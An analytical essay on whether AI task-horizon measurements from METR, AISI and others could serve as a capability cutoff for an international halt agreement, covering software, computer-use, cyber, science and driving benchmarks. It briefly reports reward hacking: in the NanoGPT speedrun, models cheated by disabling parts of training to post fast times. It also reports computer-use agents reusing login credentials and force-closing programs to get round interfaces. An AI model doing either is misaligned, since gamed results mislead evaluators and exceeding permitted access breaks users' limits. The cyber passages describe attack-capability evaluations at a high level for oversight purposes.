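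Suppose states had agreed on a cutoff of two and a half hours. On TH1.1, GPT-5 crossed it in August 2025, and would have done so even with the full 20% correction. On TH1, no model crossed it until GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, at 173 minutes, so the treaty would have taken effect three months later. The choice of tasks also changes the cutoff needed to catch the acceleration at Anthropic that began around October 2025. GPT-5 was the best public model just before it, so the limit is about two hours on TH1 and roughly three on TH1.1.

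The changes also weaken METR's argument that unusually easy or hard tasks shift every model's horizon in the same way and so leave the trend intact. Between TH1 and TH1.1, older models' horizons fell while newer models' horizons rose. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

Some of the change in measured horizons came from METR's switch from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect. To separate this effect from that of the new tasks, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. For Claude Opus 4.5, the new software lowered the horizon from 289 to 270 minutes, and the new tasks then raised it to 320. For o3, the software lowered it from 94 to 78 minutes, and the tasks raised it to 121. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes with the new software, though the confidence intervals are wide enough that chance could explain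 the difference. METR concludes that the software accounts for a relatively small share of the changes overall. It could still determine which side of a cutoff a model falls on if the model is close to it, so an agreement would have to fix the testing software as well as the tasks.

### What happened to the doubling time

The doubling time is calculated from the slope of a line fitted to the models' horizons on a logarithmic scale. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones makes the line steeper, which shortens the doubling time. From the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 54-fold on TH1 and 91-fold on TH1.1.

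| Models released | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 195.8 days (162–223) | 196.5 days |
| From 2023 | 165.3 days (129–211) | 130.8 days (107–161) |
| From 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

The match in the first row is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because METR didn't run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks and the TH1.1 figure uses their TH1 horizons. In the second row, where every model has results on the collection in question, the doubling time is a fifth shorter on TH1.1 than on TH1, and only just inside the TH1 interval. That interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, but TH1 and TH1.1 share many tasks, so one would expect a smaller difference.

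The choice of period affects the measured growth rate even more than the choice of task collection. On TH1.1, the horizon grows about 3.6-fold a year if the trend line starts in 2019 and about 17-fold if it starts in 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, estimates tenfold growth a year for the recent period and about threefold before 2024. It predicts that slower growth will return in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning will take up a large share of companies' computing budgets and can't expand as quickly.

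TH1.1 increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 tasks, compared with 6 of the 14 in TH1. The interval accounts for the choice of tasks and the luck of individual runs, but it is calculated as if each human time were exact. When ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human times, the intervals widened by 14%.

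The revision also shows how hard it is to repeat old measurements. METR re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models that had them on TH1. Companies had withdrawn some of the others, and a few needed major changes to the software that gives them tools. METR tested o1-preview and one version of GPT-4 on the new tasks shortly before they were withdrawn. If a halt agreement replaced its tasks, states would need access to the older models to find out what the old cutoff corresponds to on the new scale, so developers would have to keep those models working.

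### A second software suite

SWE-bench Verified gives an outside comparison within the same domain. It consists of problems that users and developers reported in large open-source projects, such as the plotting library matplotlib and the web framework Django. Its creators kept only problems with clear descriptions and automatic tests. From late 2023 through 2024, horizons on this suite also grew exponentially, but they doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks. At those rates, going from a two-hour horizon to sixteen hours takes seven months on SWE-bench Verified and fourteen on METR's tasks.

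Kwa and colleagues suspect that the human times explain part of the gap. METR timed people who were new to the code, while annotators for SWE-bench Verified estimated how long a problem would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the project. METR's contractors took longer than the annotators had estimated, and the estimates were furthest off for the easiest problems.

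That pattern makes progress look faster than it is. For example, a problem annotated at 10 minutes might take a newcomer 40 minutes, and one annotated at 4 hours might take 5 hours. If agents advance from the first to the second, the annotated horizon grows 24-fold but the newcomer's horizon grows only 7.5-fold. An actual doubling time of 143 days would then appear to be 91 days. These numbers are invented, but an error of this kind could account for much of the difference between the suites. It would also mean that an "eight-hour" task on SWE-bench Verified is harder than an "eight-hour" task on HCAST, even though both suites test software engineering.

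### Saturation in 2026

By early 2026, the best agents were close to the upper limit of METR's tasks. Most of the tasks used to estimate the original horizons took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart that month, and its estimate of the model's horizon was about 12 hours after the March correction.

The 12-hour estimate surprised people who follow the subject professionally. In January, Ajeya Cotra had forecast that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be under 15. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that by March this forecast already felt much too conservative. She doesn't take the estimate literally, because the suite has so few very long tasks. David Rein of METR, quoted by Lee, was blunter: "When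 we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

Horizon estimates are noisy when an agent fails very few tasks. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite are ten tasks of 16 hours each, and the curve has β = 0.6. An agent that solves five of them has a horizon of 16 hours. Solving six gives a horizon of 26 hours, seven gives 43, eight gives 79, and nine gives about 200. At ten out of ten, the formula gives no finite answer. A few lucky runs or one badly written task can therefore change the result from two working days to two working weeks. Real suites have other tasks that steady the estimate, but they don't remove the problem.

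On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an estimated task horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The newsletter article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* placed the model at the upper edge of the range that METR could measure.

A lower bound like this is still useful for some cutoffs. An agent with a horizon of at least 16 hours would very probably have crossed an 8-hour cutoff, but inspectors could not have told whether it had crossed a 40-hour one. Claude Opus 4.6 was a harder case than Mythos even at 8 hours, because its interval began at about 5 hours and its horizon could have been on either side of the cutoff.

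Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI progress, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the talk of saturation is exaggerated. He points out that the tasks run out only at a 50% success rate, and that requiring 80% or 95% leaves plenty of room to measure progress. He adds that 50% is a low bar for reliable work, and that engineers' real projects can last months or years.

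A drafter could gain some time before the suites run out of hard enough tasks by writing the cutoff as an 80% horizon. At the usual ratio between the two horizons, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about three or four hours, a range where METR has better data on how long humans take. The gain is limited because METR calculates both figures from the same curve, and the whole curve becomes less certain when agents rarely fail on long tasks. A 50% cutoff may also be more demanding than it sounds. METR's skilled professionals succeeded in only 51% of their own attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench, which suggests that a 50% success rate on these tasks is not a weak result, although the comparison isn't fair because people may have abandoned some tasks for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

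### TH2 and the November 2026 update

METR responded by building longer tasks, and published its next collection, TH2, on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities have continued to improve exponentially on the new tasks, while agents remain weaker at work that needs judgement. The article gives a doubling time of four months on the previous chart, which is close to the 131 days METR found on TH1.1 for models since 2023 and much shorter than the seven months in the original paper.

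For a halt agreement, the most useful result is that progress on checkable work continued past the old ceiling, to longer tasks. This makes it less likely that the high readings of early 2026 came from a suite with too few hard tasks, as a sceptic could argue until November, although it doesn't show that every earlier reading was accurate.

The human times for TH2's longest tasks are estimates because measuring them would take so many hours of work. METR's entire first collection took 2,529 hours of human attempts. Ten tasks of 100 hours each, with three successful attempts per task, would take 3,000 hours even if nobody failed. If half the attempts failed after equally long efforts, the total would be 6,000 hours, or $900,000 at $150 an hour. That is a large expense for a nonprofit, but a group of governments that wanted a cutoff of several working weeks could easily pay for the measurements.

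Fithian recommends reading any horizon alongside plots of how well the curve fits the tasks, particularly when a suite adds longer ones. Kinniment and colleagues include diagnostics of this kind with the November update. Their evidence covers public models, so it doesn't show how far ahead unreleased models are. A treaty body with the right to test internal models could run the same tasks on them.

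### An open-ended test: the NanoGPT speedrun

Longer tasks will eventually saturate too if they are scored pass or fail. METR has also tried a test without a pass mark. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on the same hardware. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 documented steps. Finding the next improvement is real, though small-scale, machine-learning research.

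According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR compares how much a person and an agent could each speed up training on the same budget, with the agent's budget including the cost of running the AI and its experiments. Agents often do better on small budgets and fall behind on large ones. The budget at which both speed up training equally is the agent's "expenditure horizon".

The evidence for the human side of the comparison is limited. METR interviewed two of the project's most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours for a 1% speed-up, most of it spent on ideas that failed. Assuming $150 an hour, METR estimates a cost of about $2,500 per percentage point but stresses that this figure is very uncertain.

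The agents started from a record set in March 2026, after volunteers had found most of the easy gains, and could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and their apparent gains were random variation in training times. GPT-5.5 achieved a speed-up of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At the human rate, $10,000 should buy about 4%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, compared with roughly $250,000 of human effort on the project so far.

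These results, which The Decoder calls underwhelming, are closer to the ordinary horizons than they appear. At $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work, which is roughly comparable to the 16 hours or more that METR estimated for Mythos Preview. GPT-5's failure is also consistent with its horizon on TH1.1, which was about three and a half hours, because a 1% gain takes a person 16 hours. The two measures define success differently, so the agreement may be partly luck, but it is some evidence that METR's automatically scored tasks still reflect actual research.

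The ideas were less impressive. The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70% of them could in principle go into the project, but considered most to be adjustments to existing settings. He called one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5 the "coolest one". The models cheated several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish, which produced a good time but made the method useless. Inspectors therefore couldn't rely on times alone and would need an expert to read the winning code.

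As the basis for a cutoff, the speedrun would have a much higher ceiling than a suite of pass-or-fail tasks, but it is only one project, and a developer could train a model specifically for it. A limit in dollars would also move with prices. If running an agent cost half as much, its expenditure horizon would rise even if its ideas were no better. That may be appropriate for a danger that depends on how much research AI can do, but it would be an odd trigger for a treaty about AI's abilities.

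The study also tested every agent working alone, whereas researchers usually choose the promising ideas themselves and hand over the parts that AI does well. METR expects that, in theory, a sensible combination of the two would beat either humans or AI alone, though in some of its earlier work people did worse with AI than without it. A proper test would have the same researchers work with and without AI under controlled conditions. METR also tested no model newer than Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic claims that its successor, Opus 5, wastes less effort on dead ends and checks its own work more reliably. A low score on the speedrun would most directly reflect weakness in those two abilities.

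## Computer-use, scientific, cyber and driving tasks

Software horizons are a poor guide to hacking, laboratory work or office jobs, so a drafter worried about those needs horizons from outside software. The broadest comparison is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025. METR chose nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many AI models and some way to estimate how long the tasks take people, then calculated a horizon from each. It ran almost no new experiments.

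### Getting a horizon from published scores

METR's usual method requires a pass or fail for every agent on every task, but only percentage scores are published for most benchmarks. Some benchmarks have separate scores for easy, medium and hard questions. For those, METR used maximum likelihood to estimate the horizon h and slope β, choosing the values that would make the published scores most probable. It left out benchmarks on which success hardly depended on how long the questions take humans, such as those with questions about videos. It also found that pay did not predict difficulty on a set of freelance coding jobs.

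A single overall score fits many combinations of h and β. In that case METR assumed β = 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and searched for the h that would produce the score. If every task took people the same time t, an agent with score s would have the horizon

h = t × 2^(ln(s / (1 − s)) / β)

A score of 50% makes the logarithm zero, so h equals t. Higher scores put the horizon above t, by more when β is small.

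OSWorld, for example, is a set of 369 short tasks on a Linux desktop. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) gives a median human time of about 112 seconds and a best AI score of 42.5% in May 2025. People succeeded at 72% of the tasks, and METR divides the human time by that rate to account for failed attempts before a success. This makes t about 155 seconds. The log odds of the AI score are −0.30, and dividing by 0.6 gives −0.50, so h is 155 × 0.70, or 109 seconds. METR's own calculation uses the spread of task lengths instead of one typical length.

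METR also adjusts for guessing on multiple-choice tests. With four options, an agent that knows half the answers and guesses the rest scores 62.5%, so METR uses that score to mark the 50% horizon.

When METR tried the single-score method on its own software tasks, the results were within a factor of two of the full method's and usually within 25%. The errors can be much larger when the horizon is far from the benchmark's typical task length or the true slope isn't 0.6. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the slope is much steeper, so the single-score method exaggerated how far ahead the best models were.

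### The picture in mid-2025

| Domain | Benchmark | Source of human times | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and AI research | METR's own suites | Timed professionals for most tasks | About 100 minutes | About 4 months since 2024 |
| Science questions | GPQA Diamond | Two experts' time annotations per question | 50–200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Contest mathematics | Mock AIME | One researcher's division of the exam time | 50–200 minutes | About 3 months |
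| Contest mathematics | MATH | The same researcher's attempts at 28 problems | 50–200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Contest coding | LiveCodeBench | His recollection of similar problems | 50–200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Desktop computer use | OSWorld | Length of human demonstrations | 40–100 times shorter | Similar to software |
| Web browsing | WebArena | Recorded human sessions | 40–100 times shorter | Similar to software |
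| Driving | Tesla FSD | Distance at assumed speeds | Roughly like software | About 20 months |

Results on software, mathematics and science questions agreed, which gave some reassurance that METR's software result was not specific to its own tasks. Computer use was about two years behind but improving at a similar rate. METR found no domain where growth was slower than exponential.

The human times are much less reliable than the table suggests. Thomas Kwa, the METR researcher who did much of the work, assigned 8, 20 and 40 minutes to easy, medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems because such problems took him roughly that long when he was preparing for job interviews. He says he isn't particularly confident in these estimates.

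The AIME, a 15-question mathematics contest with a three-hour limit, shows how much such choices matter. Kwa assumed the slowest question takes five times as long as the fastest, which implies a range of about 5 to 24 minutes. He then divided each time by the chance that a strong contestant answers correctly, from 98% on the first question to 10% on the last, so the last question counts as a four-hour task, which is longer than the whole exam. It would count as a far shorter task if the reference were the very best contestants.

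The choice of domain can also produce absurd horizons. Ho cites the researcher Tamay Besiroglu's point that a similar analysis of chess would have given AI systems of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. A treaty with a cutoff based on chess would therefore have stopped AI research thirty years ago.

### Has computer use caught up?

*Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) recounts that the best model completed 12% of the tasks on the original OSWorld, while people completed 72%. By July 2026 the best agents scored above 85% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version. These tasks typically take a person about two minutes, so a high score is weak evidence that agents can do work that takes an afternoon, or that computer use has caught up with software tasks.

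*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) presents 108 workflows that are harder than those in the original OSWorld, also built by XLANG Lab. The median human time is about 1.6 hours. The times are rough because the two annotators who timed each task recorded only ranges, such as "2–5 hours".

In one task, the agent files an expense claim for a conference trip. It must find the right account codes in the travel policy, collect receipts from an inbox, check them against bank records, and look up the traveller's employee number in an old claim. One agent took 493 steps and submitted the claim with small errors in the daily allowance and a few missing images. It earned 76% of the partial credit but failed under the strict measure, which requires everything to be right.

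On that strict measure, the best agent in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks, with an average partial score of 54.8%. The paper also breaks down completion by human time for several other models, including these two:

| Human time | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| 45–90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| 90–137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
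| 137–163 minutes | 21 | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| 163–360 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% |

Neither model completed a quarter of the shortest tasks, so their 50% horizons are shorter than most tasks in the suite. On OSWorld-Verified, however, the best agents have horizons well above the length of the typical task. The true horizon should therefore lie between the typical task lengths of the two suites. Claude Opus 4.8 has a score on both.

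On the log-odds scale used in the formula above, Claude Opus 4.8's score of 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified becomes +1.62 and its 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0 becomes −1.35, a fall of 2.97. The typical human time rises from about 2.6 minutes on OSWorld-Verified, after the correction for human failures, to 96 minutes on OSWorld 2.0, which is 5.2 doublings. The slope is therefore 2.97 / 5.2, or 0.57 per doubling, close to METR's assumed 0.6. With this slope, the predicted success rate falls to 50% on tasks that take humans about 19 minutes.

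This estimate is rough because it treats every task in a suite as having the typical length, and the suites differ in more than length, a problem METR warns about when combining benchmarks. But it is good enough to show that the gap hasn't closed. Computer-use horizons rose about tenfold from the 109 seconds of May 2025, doubling roughly every four months, much as software horizons did. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, already had a software horizon of about 12 hours, 38 times the 19-minute computer-use estimate, so software was still ahead by a factor of about 40 or more in mid-2026.

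Part of that tenfold rise may have been easy, because nearly all of it took place between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that the difficulty of METR's tasks barely rises with task length. If computer use follows the same pattern, the next tenfold increase will be much harder.

OSWorld 2.0 doubts that human completion time is a good measure of how hard computer-use tasks are for agents. Of the tasks that take people less than half an hour, only 11% were also easy for agents, while 44% were hard. For example, a person can close a moving pop-up without thinking, but an agent that works from occasional screenshots clicks where the button used to be. The paper concludes that horizon trends from software "transfer only partially" to computer use.

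Later reports are hard to compare with the June results. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) lists partial-credit scores of 30.5% and 56.4% on OSWorld 2.0 for the smaller and larger versions of one model. Even the higher score may go with few completed tasks, as it did for Claude Opus 4.8. Some other results in the same comparison use task files updated in September. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gave its agent a command line as well as the screen, and used the agent's own underlying model to grade answers that needed judgement. XLANG Lab advises comparing scores only within one official release of the benchmark. The NorthCUA report also lists a score of 64.2% for Qwen-CUA, a specialised model, on WebArena, where agents work on copies of everyday websites.

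Success also varies by operating system. In *OS-Omni* (2026), a set of 300 tasks on computers, phones and websites, three leading models outperformed people on Linux. The best model score was 25.6 percentage points below the human score on macOS and 33.5 points below it on iOS, Apple's phone system. A cutoff based on Linux tasks alone would overstate what agents can do on the devices that many office workers use.

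A computer-use score may also measure programming instead of visual skill. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on OSWorld 2.0 writing code or manipulating files directly. It passed a browser game meant to test quick reactions by writing a script that read the pixels and pressed the keys. In about a third of the runs XLANG Lab examined, agents bypassed the visible interface, for instance by forcing programs to close or reusing login credentials. Many workplaces would forbid this, even if an employer might not otherwise care how the work gets done.

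### Cyber tasks

Cyber horizons are much closer to software horizons, and governments have a more direct source for them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained computer systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports how its estimates changed:

- In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons doubled every 8 months.
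- In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months for models since late 2024.
- Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then came out well above both trends.

The November doubling time of 8 months means growth of about 2.8 times a year, and the February estimate of 4.7 months means nearly 6 times. A treaty planner who relied on the November figure would have been badly wrong within a few months. The February estimate didn't depend on any single model, and stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one was left out. AISI doesn't yet know whether the latest two models began a faster trend or were a one-off jump.

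AISI uses an 80% success rate, so its figures look small next to METR's usual 50% figures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% cyber horizon of 16 minutes. In software, METR found that 50% horizons are four to six times as long as 80% horizons. If the same ratio held for cyber tasks, the model's 50% cyber horizon would be between one and one and a half hours, compared with about two hours on METR's software tasks.

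The agents were also limited to 2.5 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) per task. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. Even with it, Mythos Preview completed all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, every time. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI lifted the limit. The longest task takes 12 hours, and AISI has only a few measured human times for these six. It timed experts on just over a third of the whole suite and used expert estimates for the rest.

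These results are strong evidence that agents have already passed a cyber cutoff of a few hours, but poor evidence about a cutoff of several days, because the suite can no longer show where the best agents begin to fail. AISI's larger exercises are more informative. In "The Last Ones", an agent that already has a foothold must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second exercise in 3 of 10, which no model had done before, including the earlier version of Mythos Preview. Inspectors would therefore need to retest a model as its developer continues to train it. The networks had no active defenders, and AISI doesn't use the exercises to calculate horizons because it has only two.

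Independent studies broadly agree on how fast horizons are growing but not on how long they are. In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) applied METR's method to five sets of tasks and found a doubling time of about five months. The best models at the time had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes. In *Extending Cyber Task Horizons*, Peters (2025) acknowledges that the earlier work relied heavily on AI to estimate the human times, and that all of its longer tasks came from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a deliberately weakened system to find a hidden piece of text. Replying to a reader of his original note, he accepted that his contest times could largely explain why his horizons were so far below METR's.

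Peters then helped set up Lyptus Research, an Australian nonprofit, and repeated the work with ten professional security experts, as he recounts in a grant report, *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. It puts the horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours, with a limit of two million tokens per task.

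The rise from 6 minutes to 3 hours would be almost five doublings in well under a year, far more than either study's growth rate implies. Better human times and different tasks probably account for most of the difference. Three hours is a quarter of METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in software, though the token limit may explain some of that gap. In cyber, the choice of human times has therefore changed the measured horizon more than a year of AI progress would.

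### Scientific knowledge and scientific work

METR's science figure comes from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. *Cross-domain time horizon*, Kwa's preliminary version of the comparison, estimated Gemini 2.5 Pro's horizon at about 110 minutes. But the best models no longer do much worse on questions that take experts longer, so the fitted curve is almost flat and a longer horizon on this benchmark would mostly reflect noise.

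Answering such questions is also a small part of science. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that AI systems working alone outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge. It separately reports that they help non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them. This second finding measures what people can do with AI help, so it doesn't provide a task horizon for an agent.

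METR's comparison includes no laboratory work. METR says it might later add ProtocolQA, a test of knowledge about laboratory procedures, but that too consists of questions. A horizon for real experiments would be harder to define because much of the time is spent waiting, which is rare in software tasks. If an experiment needs two hours of handling and a week for cells to grow, it could count as a two-hour task or a week-long one. The two-hour figure better measures the skill involved, but drafters would have to specify in the agreement that waiting time doesn't count.

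Human completion times are now available for some of the computer work that supports science. Research and education is one of the largest groups of tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which includes software for plotting data and managing references. In another of its tasks, agents had to rebuild a machine part from an engineering drawing, and they produced plausible brackets with the wrong geometry. These tasks are useful evidence of how well agents can assist scientists, but they show little about whether agents could choose an experiment or interpret a surprising result. The research tasks with the best data on human completion times are still the machine-learning problems in RE-Bench.

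### Driving

For driving, METR used reports from Tesla owners with the company's Full Self-Driving software. It converted distances into human time by assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways, and counted an hour without the driver taking over as success at an hour-long task.

The calculation assumes that the risk of failure is the same in every minute. If drivers take over once every 100 minutes on average, the chance of completing a drive of t minutes without a takeover is 2.718^(−t/100). This is 99% at one minute, 80% at 22 minutes and 50% at 69 minutes. A car with a 50% horizon of over an hour would therefore still be useless as a taxi, so a 50% horizon is an odd measure for work where one failure can kill somebody.

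The horizon doubled about every 20 months on these data. Kwa's preliminary version found a sixfold improvement in three years, or a doubling every 14 months, so even the growth rate is uncertain. Drivers may also switch the system on only where they expect it to work.

A reader raised a more serious objection in reply to Kwa, arguing that a capability measure should follow the best system and that Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla. Kwa agreed that he would like Waymo's data, but the company doesn't publish what he needs. He mentioned claims of one intervention every 17,000 miles but didn't believe them without a precise definition. At 30 miles an hour, that rate would give a horizon of nearly 400 hours. METR's driving result is best read as evidence about one company's product up to mid-2025, and would be a very weak basis for a halt on training general AI models.

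### Why the domains differ

In 2025, the obvious explanation for the computer-use gap was poor vision and mouse control. In a sample of 550 failures on the original OSWorld, more than 75% involved inaccurate clicks. Kwa had guessed instead that models were good at taking in long texts but bad at acting coherently, and a commenter replied that the cause was mostly poor vision and mouse skills. WebArena results were some evidence against the commenter's explanation, because agents there could read the web pages as text and still had very short horizons.

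By 2026, Kwa's explanation fitted the evidence better. XLANG Lab found that GPT-5.5 had trouble reading or using the screen in 20% of its runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 46%. In about 85% of each model's runs, the final result missed some requirement, even when it looked plausible. The agents forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task, and submitted work without checking it, problems that better screen reading alone wouldn't fix.

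Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to make a mistake that ruins the task. OSWorld tasks took about 30 steps and the leading agents completed roughly 81% of them. If every step carries the same risk, that implies a fatal mistake about once in 140 steps. Claude Opus 4.7 needed 318 steps on average on OSWorld 2.0 when it took one action at a time. At the same error rate it should complete 11% of the tasks, and it completed 13.9%. To complete half, it would have to cut its error rate to about one in 460 steps. Length alone could therefore explain most of the drop between the two suites, although real errors are less evenly spread than this calculation assumes.

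Good tools make it easier to recover from errors. In programming, tests immediately show that something is broken, and an agent can easily try again. In one OS-Omni task, an agent submitted the same bank transfer twice, with no test to catch the error. Agents on OSWorld 2.0 spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing mistakes, so they may depend heavily on an environment that makes mistakes obvious.

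How easily a task can be rewarded in training also matters. In the discussion of Kwa's preliminary results, a commenter called hard mathematics just about the easiest long task to train for, because it needs no images or outside tools and the correct answer is known. Capture-the-flag contests have a similar advantage, because finding the hidden text proves success. Computer use used to be harder to reward automatically, but *cua-speedrun* (2026) describes specialised models that learn in many generated environments with checkable results. This probably helps explain the rapid rise on OSWorld and the weaker results on Apple's systems, which are harder to copy in large numbers.

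Published benchmarks may overstate what AI can do in the domains they represent. METR expects them to be easier than real work in the same field, because tasks that are cheap to run and score are also easy to train on. Its comparison also barely covers management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

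## Messy tasks and real work inside AI companies

Horizons also vary within software and AI research, depending on how closely the tasks resemble ordinary work. METR's tasks are unusually tidy. OpenAI and Google have now published how often agents complete the tasks that their own researchers give them, and the success rates are much lower than benchmark horizons suggest. This makes a cutoff harder to choose, because a horizon measured on tidy tasks may overstate what agents can do at work, but agents may also already help more than their low success rates at work suggest.

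### What METR's tasks leave out

METR itself has listed the main differences, and Witkin quotes the list in his critique. A program scores every task, so the tasks can't be very open-ended or depend much on value judgements. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with other agents. Few HCAST tasks and no SWAA tasks require careful use of a limited resource. Very few tasks penalize mistakes, so an agent that breaks something can usually try again.

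Launching a large training run at an AI company involves all of these difficulties. Researchers share a limited supply of chips with colleagues, whose code changes may conflict with their own. A wrong setting can waste days of computing, and nobody has a test to determine whether a strange early result is a bug or a discovery.

Lee adds that people at work are often unsure which task needs doing, and their goals may change along the way. They may also disagree about whether the finished work is good, which is especially a problem for a horizon because it is based only on passes and failures.

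### METR's messiness experiment

Kwa and colleagues tested how much these differences matter by scoring the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether resources are limited, whether the problem is novel, and whether the environment changes while the agent works. They adjusted for how long the tasks take humans, so that messy tasks wouldn't look harder merely because they were longer.

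Models did worse on messier tasks, and the paper describes performance on less structured work as "much lower". When Kwa and colleagues read failed runs, they noticed that agents struggled most when they got no clear feedback on their progress or had to look for information that the task didn't supply.

Success still rose at a similar rate on the messier and tidier tasks, with no sign of levelling off on the messier ones. If this holds generally, messiness only delays progress, and a drafter could allow for the delay. For example, if messiness cuts an agent's horizon to a quarter, horizons on messy tasks would be two doublings behind those on tidy ones, or eight months at a doubling time of four months. States could use tidy tasks, which are much easier to score, and set the cutoff higher to compensate.

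The experiment only weakly supports doing so, because even its messiest tasks had automatic scoring and no other agents. It compared tidy tasks with somewhat less tidy ones, using models released up to early 2025. Kwa and colleagues accept that progress could be meaningfully slower on the full range of tasks in a software engineer's job.

### When the tests pass but the work isn't usable

Code can pass every automatic test and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. It may duplicate something that already exists, be too confusing to maintain, or break a feature that no test covers. Holistic scoring would count such code as a failure, which is why METR's agents do substantially worse under it. According to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR also studied SWE-bench Verified tasks to learn how well benchmark success translates into real-world effectiveness.

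Even a modest rejection rate can shorten a horizon a lot. The agent from the first section has a 50% horizon of four hours and β = 0.6. If reviewers reject the same share of its passing work at every task length, it must pass the tests more than half the time for half of its attempts to be usable, and it can do that only on tasks shorter than four hours.

| Share of passing work that reviewers accept | Test pass rate needed for 50% usable work | 50% horizon under holistic scoring |
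|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 4 hours |
| 80% | 62.5% | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 60% | 83% | 37 minutes |
| 50% | 100% | None |

If reviewers reject half of the work that passes tests, the agent has no 50% horizon, however often it passes. Real reviewers probably reject a larger share of the work on long tasks, where there is more to get wrong, and that would shorten the horizon further.

Whether this stricter, holistic score is a better basis for the cutoff depends on which danger the cutoff is meant to warn of. If an agent writes a program that would take a person four hours, and a reviewer needs twenty minutes to repair it, the agent has saved most of the work but scores zero. A cutoff based on holistic scoring would therefore tend to come late for AI that speeds up research while people still check its work. It is better suited to warning of agents that work unchecked, since no one would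 be there to make the repairs.

### Tasks that depend on judgement

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's first results on tasks of this kind alongside its new horizons. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks resemble choosing a research question, or spotting a flaw in a colleague's reasoning, more closely than anything in HCAST does.

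Models are improving at evaluation design, though. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A design can presumably clear that bar without being useful, given what the staff thought of the designs. The speed of this progress is also hard to measure, because the ratings don't convert into hours of human work. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

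*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, reports a longer test of research judgement. The team asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers for their main research questions, then set agents to answer them. Each agent had six days and thousands of dollars to spend on AI use and computing. The agents couldn't have learned the answers in training or found them online. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the agents' work.

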